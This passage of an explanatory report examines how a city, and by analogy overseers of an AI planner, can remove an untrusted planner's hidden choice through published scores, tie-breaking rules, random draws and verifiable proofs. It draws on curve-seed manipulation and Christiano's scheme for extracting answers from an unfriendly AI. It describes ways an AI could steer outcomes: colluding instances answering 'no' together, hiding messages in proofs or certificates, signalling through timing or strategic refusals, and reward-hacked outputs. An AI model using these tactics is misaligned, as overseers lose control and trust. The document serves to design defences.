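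There is still a choice of which figure to announce. The 2026 paper calls for a figure q that the predictor would still give after taking the announcement of q into account. If several figures qualify, software outside the predictor picks one by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none qualifies, the software can pick the figure that comes closest.

The single right answer also depends on the prior and the data, so anyone who can tamper with them can steer the answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with them. The city in the clinic example similarly assumes that its census and road map haven't been rigged.

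No real system will compute these probabilities exactly, and this creates a problem much like the optimality gap. Many predictors can be equally close to the target overall while making different errors. The paper's case for accuracy assumes that, with enough training, the predictor comes as close as desired to the target on nearly all the questions people actually ask it. For a predictor that is still some way off, the paper proves a different kind of result:

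chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with about the same training loss. C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share. The proof assumes that such a C exists and then takes a few lines. The bound is useful only if C × R is small. The paper argues that it is, but gives no practical way to calculate either number.

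The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, with 100 safety-critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error in the dangerous direction, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The example assumes independence only for illustration, and the theorem doesn't rely on it. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training doesn't directly push it towards dangerous ones.

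This reasoning works better for disasters than for steering. The paper sets aside harms that a single mistaken answer could cause, but one slightly wrong number may be enough to change where a clinic is built. If two sites differ by half a percent in predicted attendance, a one percent error can reverse their ranking. The city would then depend on the predictor having no reason to favour the developer. That protection is valuable if the training works as intended, but it rests on the system's motives, which the city hoped not to rely on.

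A predictor of this kind also isn't a planner, and the 2025 paper warns that asking it to produce plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking systems. It might be safer to use the predictor to help compute the score. For each plan, it could estimate the chance of leaving a clinic overcrowded, and the city's published rule would then determine which plan is chosen.

### When the score is wrong

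The main objection to this method is that the best-scoring plan may be a bad one, even if the planner has no choice. A score is an imperfect measure of what people want, and a search for the highest score tends to find the plans whose scores most exceed their real value.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives the example of a language model that can produce three outputs. Each output's reward is 0.6 times its true chance of being acceptable, plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that the raters happened to like.

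| Output | How often the model produces it | True chance of being acceptable | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Always picking the output with the highest reward selects C, which is acceptable only 40% of the time. This is worse than ignoring the reward and letting the model produce outputs at its usual rates, which would be acceptable 74.3% of the time.

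Ordinary testing might not have revealed the problem. Across the outputs the model normally produces, the correlation between reward and true acceptability is about 0.88. Somebody who checked 50 of these outputs would have a 36% chance of never seeing C.

Moderate use of the reward does help. Gans considers training that gradually shifts the model toward higher-reward outputs. At first this mostly replaces B with A, and the average acceptability rises to about 0.86. With stronger optimisation, the model increasingly produces C, and the average falls toward 0.4.

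The damage from a strict maximum depends on the kind of error in the score. In the standard example, suppose each plan's score is its true quality plus an independent error with the same bell-curve spread. The best-scoring plan then has an average true quality of about 2.3, compared with 3.24 under a perfect score and 0 for a random plan. Suppose instead that the score is exact, except that each plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a data mistake that adds 10 points. There is a 63% chance that at least one plan has such a mistake, and then a mis-scored plan wins. The average true quality falls to about 1.4, and most of the time the city gets a fairly ordinary plan while believing it has the best of 1,000. The city should therefore look for rare, large mistakes, such as a footbridge that the road map lists as a road, before adopting a strict maximum.

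These problems come from errors in the score, not from steering by the planner. In the three-output example, a planner told to maximise the reward has to return C whatever its own goals are, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the reward. The city can look for an error in a published score by asking why the winning plan won, and it can correct the error for every later plan. It can't correct a planner's hidden goal that way. However, if the planner helped write the score, the error may itself be steering.

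After finding an error, the city should publish a corrected score and restart the planning. Those correcting the score shouldn't rely on the planner's account of what went wrong, since the planner could call any result it dislikes a mistake. Review can also catch some errors before they matter. If reviewers could tell that C was acceptable less than half the time and refused it, the highest-scoring remaining output would be A, the best of the three.

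Accepting near-best plans can help when the score is flawed, but only if the planner is well-intentioned. The rewards of A and C differ by about 3%. If the city accepted any plan within 5% of the maximum, a planner aiming for a good result could return A, which is acceptable 90% of the time, but a planner with a reason to prefer C could return C. Under a strict maximum, both would have to return C.

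## Breaking ties by a rule set in advance

When several plans tie for the best score, the city needs another rule to pick one, and it should publish that rule before planning starts.

### Where ties come from

Coarse scores produce many ties. If the city rounds average travel time to whole minutes, hundreds of clinic plans might score 14 minutes. A pass-or-fail test is even coarser because it ranks every passing plan equally. Under the health department's three conditions alone, all of the nearly 28,000 passing plans tie.

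Symmetry creates ties even when the score is exact. The study by Sioshansi and colleagues includes two identical generating units. If an electricity schedule runs only one of them, swapping the two gives a different schedule with exactly the same cost.

The city can eliminate some ties by scoring more finely, for example to the second, but this helps only if the data are accurate enough to make the extra digits meaningful. If travel times are accurate to about a minute, the seconds are mostly noise, and choosing a plan because it is three seconds faster is about as arbitrary as choosing it by name. It is also riskier, because someone who supplies the data could shift a figure by three seconds without anyone noticing.

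### Five tied plans

Suppose five clinic plans tie at 14 minutes. They share four of their six sites and differ only in the other two. The developer owns Old Mill and Quay.

| Last two sites | Building cost (millions) | Bus routes | Parking spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey, Park | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Canal, Market | 29 | 7 | 25 |
| Depot, Park | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| Harbour, Station | 31 | 8 | 15 |
| Old Mill, Quay | 30 | 4 | 60 |

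One simple rule picks the plan with the shortest description and breaks any remaining ties alphabetically. Abbey–Park and Depot–Park have the fewest letters, nine each, and Abbey–Park comes first alphabetically, so the rule picks it. The planner cannot affect this result unless it can influence the names. Anyone can check the order of the five plans by hand, though showing that no unlisted plan comes earlier can be much harder. Because the rule uses only the names, it picks Abbey–Park even though that plan costs more than Depot–Park and has fewer bus routes and less parking.

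The city could avoid that result by applying a list of secondary criteria in turn. If building cost comes first, Canal–Market and Depot–Park remain, and if bus routes come second, Canal–Market wins. This also removes the planner's choice, and it keeps some of the quality that an alphabetical rule would lose. But it requires more data, which the planner must not supply, and the result depends heavily on the order of the criteria. With cost first and parking second, Depot–Park wins. Harbour–Station wins if bus routes come first, and the developer's plan wins if parking does. So anyone who can set the order of these three criteria can choose among four of the five plans, which is 2 bits. Plans can also still be tied after every criterion has been applied, so the list needs a final rule such as alphabetical order.

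A third option is to put the plans in a random order that nobody can predict. The city closes the candidate list, waits for a public random number, and combines that number with each plan's description. It then runs each combination through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The plan with the lowest result wins. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force randomly picks the voting members of a committee from a pool of volunteers.

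Each of the five plans has a one in five chance of being chosen, and neither the planner nor the city can favour one. The only reason the city can give residents near the losing sites is that another plan was drawn at random.

### What the rule throws away

If the tied plans are equally good, the city loses nothing by using a tie-breaking rule, but other people may still care which plan is chosen. If different companies own the two identical generating units, a rule that always runs the lower-numbered unit will pay the same company every day, while drawing a new random number each day would split the work between them.

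When a coarse score hides real differences in quality between tied plans, the plan chosen by a tie-breaking rule may not be the best one. If the city in the standard example of 1,000 approved plans rounds each quality score to the nearest whole standard deviation, about five plans tie for the best score on average. Choosing freely among them would gain the planner about 0.96 standard deviations on its hidden goal, and a tie-breaking rule unrelated to that goal removes this gain. The chosen plan's quality averages 2.99, compared with 3.24 for the best plan under the exact scores.

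The loss of 0.25 is relative to an honest planner that could see the differences hidden by the rounding, which would have returned the plan worth 3.24. A planner that chose purely by its hidden goal would have averaged 2.99, the same as the rule. So the tie-break lowers the value of the result only to the extent that the planner would have used its freedom to choose better plans.

### One permitted description for each plan

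A rule that orders plans by their descriptions is only as reliable as the descriptions. If the planner writes "Mill" instead of "Old Mill", the description of the developer's plan shortens to eight letters and the rule selects that plan.

Random ordering has a similar weakness. If the planner submits the developer's plan in ten different wordings, the plan has ten of the fourteen entries and wins 71% of the time. If the planner learns the random number before the list closes, it needs only one entry. It can try 4,096 wordings in private and submit the one with the lowest hash, which will beat the other four plans 99.9% of the time.

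A standard form prevents this by allowing only one description of each plan. For example, the city could number its sites from 01 to 20 and describe each plan by its six site numbers in order of opening. Every description would have twelve digits, so none could be shorter than another, and the planner would have no wording to vary. If the opening order didn't matter, the form would have to list the sites in numerical order, because otherwise each set of six sites would have 720 descriptions. The city should convert the plans itself and delete any duplicates.

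But whoever numbers the sites can give the numbers 01 to 06 to the sites of a favourite plan, in the order they open. That plan's description is then 010203040506, the first one possible, so it wins any tie it is part of. Controlling the numbering is therefore as good as choosing freely among the tied plans. The city would do better to use numbers that existed before the project, such as those in the land registry.

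Standard forms are harder to design for more complicated plans. If a plan is a computer program, no general method can decide whether two programs always do the same thing, so no standard form can merge all the equivalent ones. If the rule is to pick the shortest program, the choice also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for the developer's plan, that plan would be the shortest.

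### Unexplained numbers in a cryptographic standard

Choosing the rule can be a way of choosing the plan. Cryptography offers a well-documented case of people worrying about exactly this. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web, and its users need to agree on a curve, such as

y² = x³ − 3x + b

with a particular value of b, where the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, nearly all values of b should be secure as far as anyone knows, but in principle somebody could engineer one that weakens the encryption. The curve's designer is in much the same position as the clinic planner, since many curves pass every public test and the tests don't show why the designer picked one of them.

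In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves. Each curve's coefficient b came from hashing an arbitrary-looking 160-bit number called a seed, so the designer couldn't choose b directly. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the NSA knew about.

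Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, showed how little computing such a search would take. As a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness, they looked for curves in which b, written in hexadecimal, starts with BADA55EC. A random b would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. Using a similar hashing procedure and 41 graphics processors, they found a 256-bit example within seven hours.

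The suspicion had some basis, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. According to Cook, doubts about the seeds held back adoption of the curves. Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled that the seeds came from hashing a humorous message, but he couldn't remember what it said.

*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from timestamps. Someone had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock, read off 20 bytes at a time, and tested each result as a seed. Valsorda reimplemented the method to verify it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The 876th candidate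 had also passed the known tests, but the NSA skipped it, as it did about half of the valid seeds. Nobody has found out why.

Valsorda defends the curves largely by counting how many bits of choice the NSA had in selecting them. Even if it could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 valid candidates after it, it would have had barely 30 bits. A technique Bernstein and Lange described for targeting a rare class of weak curves would have used 70. Thirty bits would be more than enough to find a curve with a weakness shared by one in a million, so the count alone doesn't rule out every kind of sabotage. Valsorda also accepts Koblitz and Menezes's argument that the NSA is unlikely to have known of a weakness that public researchers haven't found in over 25 years.

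The NSA seems to have used a method that left it fairly little choice, but others suspected the agency for decades because it didn't publish the method. It could have avoided this suspicion by announcing the method and the starting time in advance.

### A million innocent-looking rules

Other designers tried to avoid suspicion by using familiar constants instead of unexplained seeds. Brainpool, a German consortium, started from the digits of e. Bernstein and colleagues found that this leaves the designer far more choice than it appears to, because every step from the constant to the curve can reasonably be done in several ways. They implemented the following options.

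| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Constant (17 such as π, e and √2, plus reciprocals) | almost 34 |
| Where to start reading its digits | about 2 |
| Rounding or cutting off the last digit | about 1.5, as the results often agree |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of a counter | 9 |
| Length of the input to the hash | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| How to get two coefficients from one seed | 8 |

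Together, these choices give about a million procedures, or 20 bits. This time the researchers looked for the string BADA55 anywhere in one of a curve's coefficients, where it has about a one in 136,000 chance of appearing. Several of the procedures produced it. One starts from cos(1), and its description is simpler than Brainpool's. The researchers estimated that further choices, such as the prime, would bring the number of natural-sounding procedures above a billion.

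According to Bernstein and colleagues, people who see only one such procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others the designer could have presented. People also may not check the one they see. The researchers found that Brainpool's published procedure didn't produce any of the standard Brainpool curves below 512 bits, and they saw no sign that anyone had pointed this out.

Dropping the constants and taking the first curve that passes the tests still leaves 294,912 options, or about 18 bits, because the designer can choose the tests, the prime and the form of the equation. "First" also has two plausible meanings, since the coefficients can be ordered by size or as successive powers of a fixed number. Requiring the fastest curve is stricter, but it still leaves up to 960 options, or nearly 10 bits. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that leaves only one option.

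Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, give a formula for what this freedom is worth. If a fraction ε of the options has the property the designer wants, and the designer can choose from N of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

which is about Nε when Nε is small. The formula assumes that the options are independent.

The same applies to the clinic city. An official could number the sites by name, postcode, land-registry number or distance from the town hall, list them by opening date or by number, compare the lists from either end, and take the first plan or the last. These choices give 32 rules, each easy to defend. If the rules behave like independent random picks, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one selects the developer's plan from the five tied plans. If all the passing plans tie, the chance that at least one rule selects a plan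 with all four of the developer's sites is 9% with 32 rules and 95% with 1,000.

Even if the rule is published before planning starts, the official who chooses it could still get the plan they want by privately running a planner beforehand to see which plan each rule would select. One protection is to use a single rule for every project, written by someone with no stake in any of them.

The city can also break ties with a random number that doesn't exist yet when it fixes the rule. Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues (2015), in *Trap Me If You Can*, proposed using lottery results as public randomness for generating curves. But a designer who decides after the draw how to turn the numbers into a curve can still try many methods. Maxwell (2016), in a mailing-list message titled *Million Dollar Curve*, therefore recommended first agreeing on exactly how to use the random number, in a document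 with a known hash, so that any later change would be obvious.

The city would therefore have to fix the standard form, the ordering method and the candidate list before the number appears. An official could then choose among a million ordering methods and gain nothing, because each would give every listed plan the same chance of being chosen. Secondary criteria such as cost and parking lack this protection, since anyone with the data can work out in advance which plan would win under them.

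## Checking that the planner returned the canonical plan

A score and a tie-breaking rule determine a single plan, but they remove the planner's choice only if the city can tell whether it received that plan. Suppose the planner submits sites 03, 07, 11, 12, 16 and 20, to open in that order, and claims that no plan has a better score and no tied plan comes earlier in the numbering. The city can confirm with one calculation that this plan averages 14 minutes, but that doesn't show how it compares with every other plan, which is what the planner's claim is about.

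For six clinics and twenty sites, a computer can check all 27.9 million plans. If the city were choosing 30 sites from 100, there would be about 3 × 10²⁵ sets of sites, and a computer that scored a billion of them a second would need over 900 million years. The city could invite others to look for a better plan, and finding one would prove the planner wrong. But if nobody finds one, a better plan may still exist, since the others may be worse at searching than the planner.

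### Extracting an answer one bit at a time

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which Paul Christiano posted on LessWrong as paulfchristiano in 2010, proposes a way to get a canonical answer from a hostile AI. He imagines an AI that is much smarter than people and wants to harm them, but wants to be released even more. Its owner can either destroy it or release it somewhere it can't affect humans, and can start new instances at will.

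His example task was to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then open. Software can check that a proof is valid. But if people read the proof, the AI could choose a valid one whose text also contains a threat or a manipulative message. Christiano therefore has the software read each proof and report only whether it is valid. The owner then proceeds as follows:

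1. Ask one instance for a proof that is one bit long. The software reports "yes" if it receives a valid proof and "no" otherwise. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't send a message through its timing.
2. Release the instance after a "yes" and destroy it after a "no". Ask a new instance for a proof two bits long, then another for three bits, and so on until a "yes" reveals the length.
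3. Ask a new instance for a proof of that length that starts with 0. A "yes" makes the first bit 0, and a "no" makes it 1. Settle each later bit in the same way.

This takes about two questions per bit, one to find the length and one to find the contents. If every instance does its best, the result is the shortest proof the AI can find and, among proofs of that length, the alphabetically first.

Suppose the shortest valid proofs are 011, 101 and 110. When the owner asks whether there is a valid proof of each length, the answer is "no" for lengths 1 and 2 and "yes" for length 3. Further questions show that a proof of length 3 starts with 0 but none starts with 00 or 010, so the result is 011, and the AI never gets to choose among the three.

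The method is slow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. At 40 characters a line, extracting a text that long would take about 11 billion questions, or 200,000 years at ten minutes per question. Christiano also sketched a version with random constraints that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on Alpöge's proof and confirmed that every step is valid, but this doesn't show whether a shorter proof exists.

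### Instances that answer "no" together

Christiano's argument for honesty is that the software never reports "yes" without a valid proof. An instance can therefore deceive the owner only by failing to supply a proof it could have found. The owner then destroys that instance, which could have gone free by supplying the proof.

But several instances could work together to deliver 110 in the example. When the owner asks for a proof starting with 0, the first instance answers "no", although 011 exists. The next one answers "no" for 10, although 101 exists, and the last one answers "yes" for 110. The instances can deliver any valid proof of any length this way, by answering "yes" only when that proof starts with the digits in the question. If the city extracted clinic plans with this method, a planner whose instances cooperated would keep all 14.8 of its selection bits.

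In the post's comments, the user jsteinhardt pointed out that the instances could settle on the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message. Yudkowsky argued that they wouldn't need to communicate, because each instance could work out what the others would do and act accordingly. He had in mind timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way.

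Christiano replied that nothing the other instances do later can make up for the destruction of an instance that sacrifices itself. Another commenter, jimrandomh, agreed that the argument holds if each instance puts its own release above everything else, but doubted that a real AI would have such preferences. For example, it might expect an AI that escaped later to undo the punishment.

Wei Dai later asked whether the instances might commit to cooperating before they knew which of them would lose by it. In the small example, an honest run produces four "no" answers to six questions (lengths 1 and 2, then 00 and 010), and the run that delivers 110 also produces four (lengths 1 and 2, then 0 and 10). An instance that adopts a policy before seeing its question therefore has a two-in-three chance of destruction whether or not it cooperates. The threat works only on an instance that decides after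 seeing its question and whose goals include nothing the others could achieve.

Christiano replied to Wei Dai, "This scheme doesn't work," and added a similar note to the post. He had already conceded in the post that the argument needed a proof of what a rational agent would do, which he didn't have.

The threat of shutdown would be even weaker against the clinic planner. If all its instances favour the developer, each may be willing to be shut down in exchange for four clinics on the developer's land.

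### Making the planner prove a "no"

The scheme fails because the owner has to take each "no" on trust. A 2022 forum post, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, proposes fixing this with interactive proofs. (A "pivotal act" here is one that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI.) In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier that has much less computing power. The planner would be the prover, and the city's own software would be the verifier.

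Randomness lets the verifier check claims that it couldn't check by reading a fixed document. Suppose the planner claims that two road networks have different layouts, meaning that no relabelling of the junctions turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its junction labels, and asks the planner which network it came from. If the layouts differ, a capable planner can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the planner can only guess. A false claim passes 20 rounds of this test about one time in a million.

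With enough rounds, this approach can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation would take. Finding the first valid proof needs only that much memory, because a computer can try the candidates in order and reuse the same memory for each. The 2022 post therefore keeps Christiano's questions about length and opening bits but requires a proof of every "no", so the planner can no longer present a later answer as the first one.

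The AI can still refuse to take part, which the post calls a "potentially fatal obstacle". The post also leaves open how much extra work the AI would have to do for the proofs.

### A canonical answer or a rejection

Computer scientists had already defined the guarantee that the city needs. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, consider problems that may have many valid solutions. In a pseudo-deterministic interactive proof, every solvable problem x has one canonical solution s(x), with two requirements:

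- With an honest prover, the verifier outputs s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs either s(x) or a rejection with probability at least 2/3.

If x has no solution, the verifier must reject with probability at least 2/3, again whatever the prover does.

The city could make errors rare by running the protocol 101 times and accepting a plan only if more than half the runs output it. A dishonest planner would then get a plan other than the canonical one accepted less than one time in a thousand. Apart from such errors, the planner can only get the canonical plan accepted or no plan at all, so it has at most 1 bit of choice, however many plans would pass review.

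Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is possible for finding a relabelling that turns one network into another with the same layout. There may be many such relabellings. For example, a square of four junctions has eight symmetries, so it can be matched to another square in eight ways, and a prover that could pick any of them would have 3 bits of choice. In the protocol, the prover first describes all the symmetries of one network to the verifier and proves that none is missing, partly by proofs like the one with the shuffled networks. It then supplies any relabelling that works. The verifier uses the symmetries to convert this into the alphabetically first relabelling, so the result is the same whichever one the prover supplied.

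The city can use the same idea when tied plans differ only by a known symmetry. For example, an electricity operator with two identical generating units can accept a schedule that runs either unit, then convert it to one that runs the lower-numbered unit.

Checking that a solution is the canonical one is probably harder for NP-complete problems. These are problems whose solutions are quick to verify as valid, and a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for all. Choosing sites and scheduling generating units are generally at least this hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if any NP-complete problem had a pseudo-deterministic proof with a fixed number of rounds, this would have an unlikely consequence for the theory of computation. The result covers every rule for choosing the canonical solution, so a cleverer tie-breaking rule wouldn't help.

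The argument works like a tournament in which each match is between two problems of the same size, at least one of which is solvable. The two are combined into the single problem "solve either of these", and the winner is the one that the canonical solution solves. So an unsolvable problem always loses to a solvable one.

Now suppose all the solvable problems of that size play a round-robin tournament. On average, a problem loses half its matches, so at least one problem loses to at least half of the others. We put that problem on a list, remove it and every problem that beat it, and repeat with the rest. Each step removes at least half of the remaining problems, so for problems described by n bits the list has only about n entries, and every solvable problem not on the list beats at least one entry. A problem that loses to every entry must therefore be unsolvable, and the canonical solutions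 prove that it lost.

So for each problem size, one short list of hints would make it about as easy to check that no solution exists as to check a given solution. This would limit the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts questions into levels. The lowest level has questions such as "is there a plan that works?" The next has questions such as "is there a working plan such that every earlier plan fails?", and each further level adds another "there is" or "for every". Most theorists expect the questions to keep getting harder from level to level, but with such proofs nothing above the third level would be harder than the third.

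This obstacle can be avoided if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem. A prover can then use the sum-check protocol to show that a solution is alphabetically first, in effect by proving that the number of earlier solutions is zero. The prover first commits to a formula for how that number depends on one of the variables. The verifier checks the formula against the claimed total, picks a random value for that variable, and asks about the next one. At the end, the verifier has to calculate only a single value itself, and if the claimed total was false, the prover's answers will almost certainly not match that value.

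The verifier does little work, but in the standard version the prover's work grows with the number of candidate plans. To choose 30 sites out of 100, the prover would have to process the same 3 × 10²⁵ sets that made checking by hand hopeless. Search methods can find good plans while skipping nearly all the candidates, and this protocol would remove most of that advantage.

### Easier problems

For problems that can be solved reasonably fast, both producing and checking the proof can be practical. Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2019), in *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, look for protocols in which checking the canonical solution takes much less work than finding it. The table shows how the work grows with problem size, ignoring minor factors.

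| Problem | Prover's work | Verifier's work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming with d variables and constraints | d^2.37 | d² |
| Pick one number from each of three lists of n so that they add to zero | n² | n^1.5 |
| Find a set that overlaps every set in another collection, with total size m | m² | m |
| Find three points in a network of n whose connections have weights adding to zero | n³ | n^2.79 |

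With three lists of a million numbers, the verifier does about a thousandth of the prover's work.

Linear programming covers problems in which amounts can vary continuously and the score and limits are weighted sums. Suppose a city has ten nurses' worth of working time to divide between the Abbey and Canal clinics, and each nurse adds one point to the score at either. Every division ties at 10 points. To break the tie, the city adds a bonus of 0.01 for each nurse at Abbey and 0.0001 for each nurse at Canal. Sending all ten to Abbey now scores 10.1. A short proof shows that no other plan scores as high. Each of the ten nurses can add at most 1.01 points, so no plan can score above 10.1, and any time spent at Canal brings the total below that.

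Every linear program has a proof of this kind, called a dual solution. Goemans and colleagues show how to choose bonuses that are too small to override a real difference in score but always leave a single best solution. However, the site problem isn't a linear program, because the city can't open part of a clinic.

Their general recipe breaks the claim "no earlier solution exists" into parts. For the plan 03, 07, 11, 12, 16, 20, the planner would prove that no tied plan starts with a site numbered below 03, that none starting with 03 has a second site below 07, and so on. Six such proofs exclude every earlier plan. Christiano's scheme uses much the same questions, but here each "no" comes with a proof. The recipe therefore works well only when the planner can give short proofs that no solution exists.

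Goemans and colleagues also suggest that an authority could use such proofs to show it had no choice over a cryptographic parameter. If the NSA could have proved this about its curves, people would have had no reason to question the seeds, but the agency could still have chosen the rule that made one curve canonical.

Without a prover's help, a canonical answer can take far more work to find than an arbitrary one. *On the Pseudo-Deterministic Query Complexity of NP Search Problems* (Goldwasser, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2021) considers the task of finding a 1 in a row of n bits, at least half of which are 1. Checking positions at random takes at most two tries on average. But an algorithm that must nearly always return the same position needs to check at least on the order of √n positions, or roughly 1,000 for a million bits.

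*Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (Aaronson, Gur and Li, 2026) describes a problem with an even larger gap. A random guess usually solves it, but an algorithm that always gives the same answer has to read a fixed share of the input, even on a quantum computer. An honest planner may therefore fail to find the canonical plan for a task even when it could easily have found a good one.

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no one had yet found an efficient way to produce a canonical prime number of a given length. *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (2023) provides one that works for infinitely many lengths. Anyone who doubts the result can run the algorithm again and should get the same number.

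### Certificates from ordinary solvers

The negative result for NP-complete problems applies to guarantees that cover every case. Many real cases have short proofs, and solvers can record them as they work.

Suppose a city has three districts and three possible sites. The first district is within half an hour of Abbey and Canal, the second of Canal and Depot, and the third of Abbey and Depot. Write A, C and D for the sites, each equal to 1 if the city opens a clinic there and 0 if not. Serving every district then requires

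A + C ≥ 1, C + D ≥ 1, A + D ≥ 1

Adding these gives 2(A + C + D) ≥ 3, so the number of clinics is at least 1.5. It must be a whole number, so it is at least 2. This proves, without trying each site, that one clinic isn't enough. So if all clinics cost the same, any plan with two clinics is the cheapest possible.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) applies this style of reasoning to automated planning. The planner outputs a plan and a certificate that no other plan has a lower cost. A separate program computes the plan's cost, and an independent verifier checks the certificate against that cost and the original task. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) takes a similar approach with another kind of solver. To prove that an answer with cost c is optimal, the solver supplies the answer and a proof that no answer has cost c − 1 or less. The checker reads the problem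 directly instead of relying on the solver's representation of it.

Such certificates are already in routine use. SAT solvers are programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and the main track of the SAT competition has required proofs for about a decade, according to *The Refutation Gap* (2026). The same paper cites a set of tools for optimisation problems with a formally verified checker and an overhead close to that of ordinary SAT solving.

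In the three-site example, Abbey–Canal, Abbey–Depot and Canal–Depot are all optimal, so an optimality certificate doesn't show which one is canonical. The city can fix this by including the tie-breaking rule in the score. If a clinic plan averages 840 seconds and its twelve-digit description is 030711121620, the city can join the two into the single number 840,030,711,121,620. A plan with a better average gets a lower number, and among plans with the same average, the one with the earliest description gets the lowest. No two plans share a number, so a certificate that a plan's number is the lowest possible proves that the plan is canonical. If numbers this large slow the solver down, it can produce separate certificates for the score and the tie-break.

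Some problems may have only enormous certificates, and if the solver runs out of time before completing one, the city must again accept any plan within a margin. A certificate also covers only the model the city wrote, so it can't rule out a better plan that uses a twenty-first site.

The planner can put a message in the certificate, because it can usually choose among many valid ones. The city should therefore let only the checker read the certificate, and delete it afterwards. The checker has to withstand input from a hostile planner. Some commenters on Christiano's post worried that it might not, and others replied that proof-checkers are small enough to get right. Running several independent checkers, as the mathematicians did with the Riemann proof, also makes it less likely that a single bug decides the result.

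### Refusing to answer

The city has to let the planner fail sometimes, because some tasks really are too hard. Even with a perfect checker, a dishonest planner can therefore choose which tasks to fail. The 2022 post warns that an AI could use refusals to influence what people ask next and guide them towards a plan it prefers.

Suppose the city has 20 projects and uses a plan by its own staff whenever the planner fails. By choosing when to fail, the planner can choose freely between two unrelated plans, which gains it an average of 0.56 standard deviations per project, or 11.3 over all 20. If the city replaces the planner after a third failure, the average total gain is at most about 4.6, even if the planner knows all the plans in advance. But an honest planner that fails on one project in ten would also be replaced about a third of the time.

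The planner may also be able to choose when to reply. If it can reply at any second within ten minutes, it has 600 options, or 9.2 bits. Christiano and the 2022 post both avoid this by releasing the result at a fixed time and treating a late reply as a failure. The planner can then signal only by failing or not failing. However, every answer takes the full ten minutes, and an honest planner that needs eleven fails. A fixed time also doesn't block other channels, such as the computer's electricity use, so the system around the planner has to block those separately.

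The city can also decide in advance what it will ask after each possible response. Otherwise, a planner biased against the riverside site could refuse a task until officials tried a version that left the site out. But fixing the questions in advance isn't enough. Christiano's scheme fixes every follow-up question, and cooperating instances could still reach any proof because their refusals determined which questions came next.

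It is safer to fail the whole session if any proof is missing, and to keep secret which question caused the failure. In a session of 60 questions, a planner that can reveal where it stopped has 61 possible results, so it can send 5.9 bits. If it can reveal only success or failure, it can send 1 bit. A more basic limit, acknowledged in the 2022 post, is that people may not be able to write a useful sequence of questions in advance for a large project, where what to ask next depends on what they have learned.

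Comparing planners helps more here than when each could propose a different plan, because the city needs only one of them to find the canonical plan. If another planner solves a task that the first one failed, the city gets the canonical plan and learns that the task was solvable. The city can also mix in tasks for which it already has the canonical plan, to see how often the planner fails them. It can also compare failure rates on two versions of a brief with the developer's sites swapped. If the planner fails 10% of the time on one version and 20% on the other, the city would need about 200 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

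Planners with the same bias may all refuse the same tasks, and a weaker planner's failure is weak evidence of what a stronger one could have done. The 2022 post concedes that running different AIs isn't completely safe unless people can reliably predict how hard each question is. On the hardest tasks, only one planner may be able to find the canonical plan. If it returns nothing, the city can't tell whether it failed to find the plan or withheld it.

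## Drawing at random among approved plans

On the hardest tasks, the city may not be able to tell whether the plan it received is the canonical one. It can still take the choice away from the planner by choosing at random from the plans that pass review. Nobody has to prove that one plan is better than another, but the city needs a fair list and a random number that the planner can't influence.

### Running the draw

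The city takes six steps:

1. Collect candidate plans.
2. Review all of them by the same standard and discard those that fail.
3. Merge entries that amount to the same plan.
4. Number the remaining plans and freeze the list.
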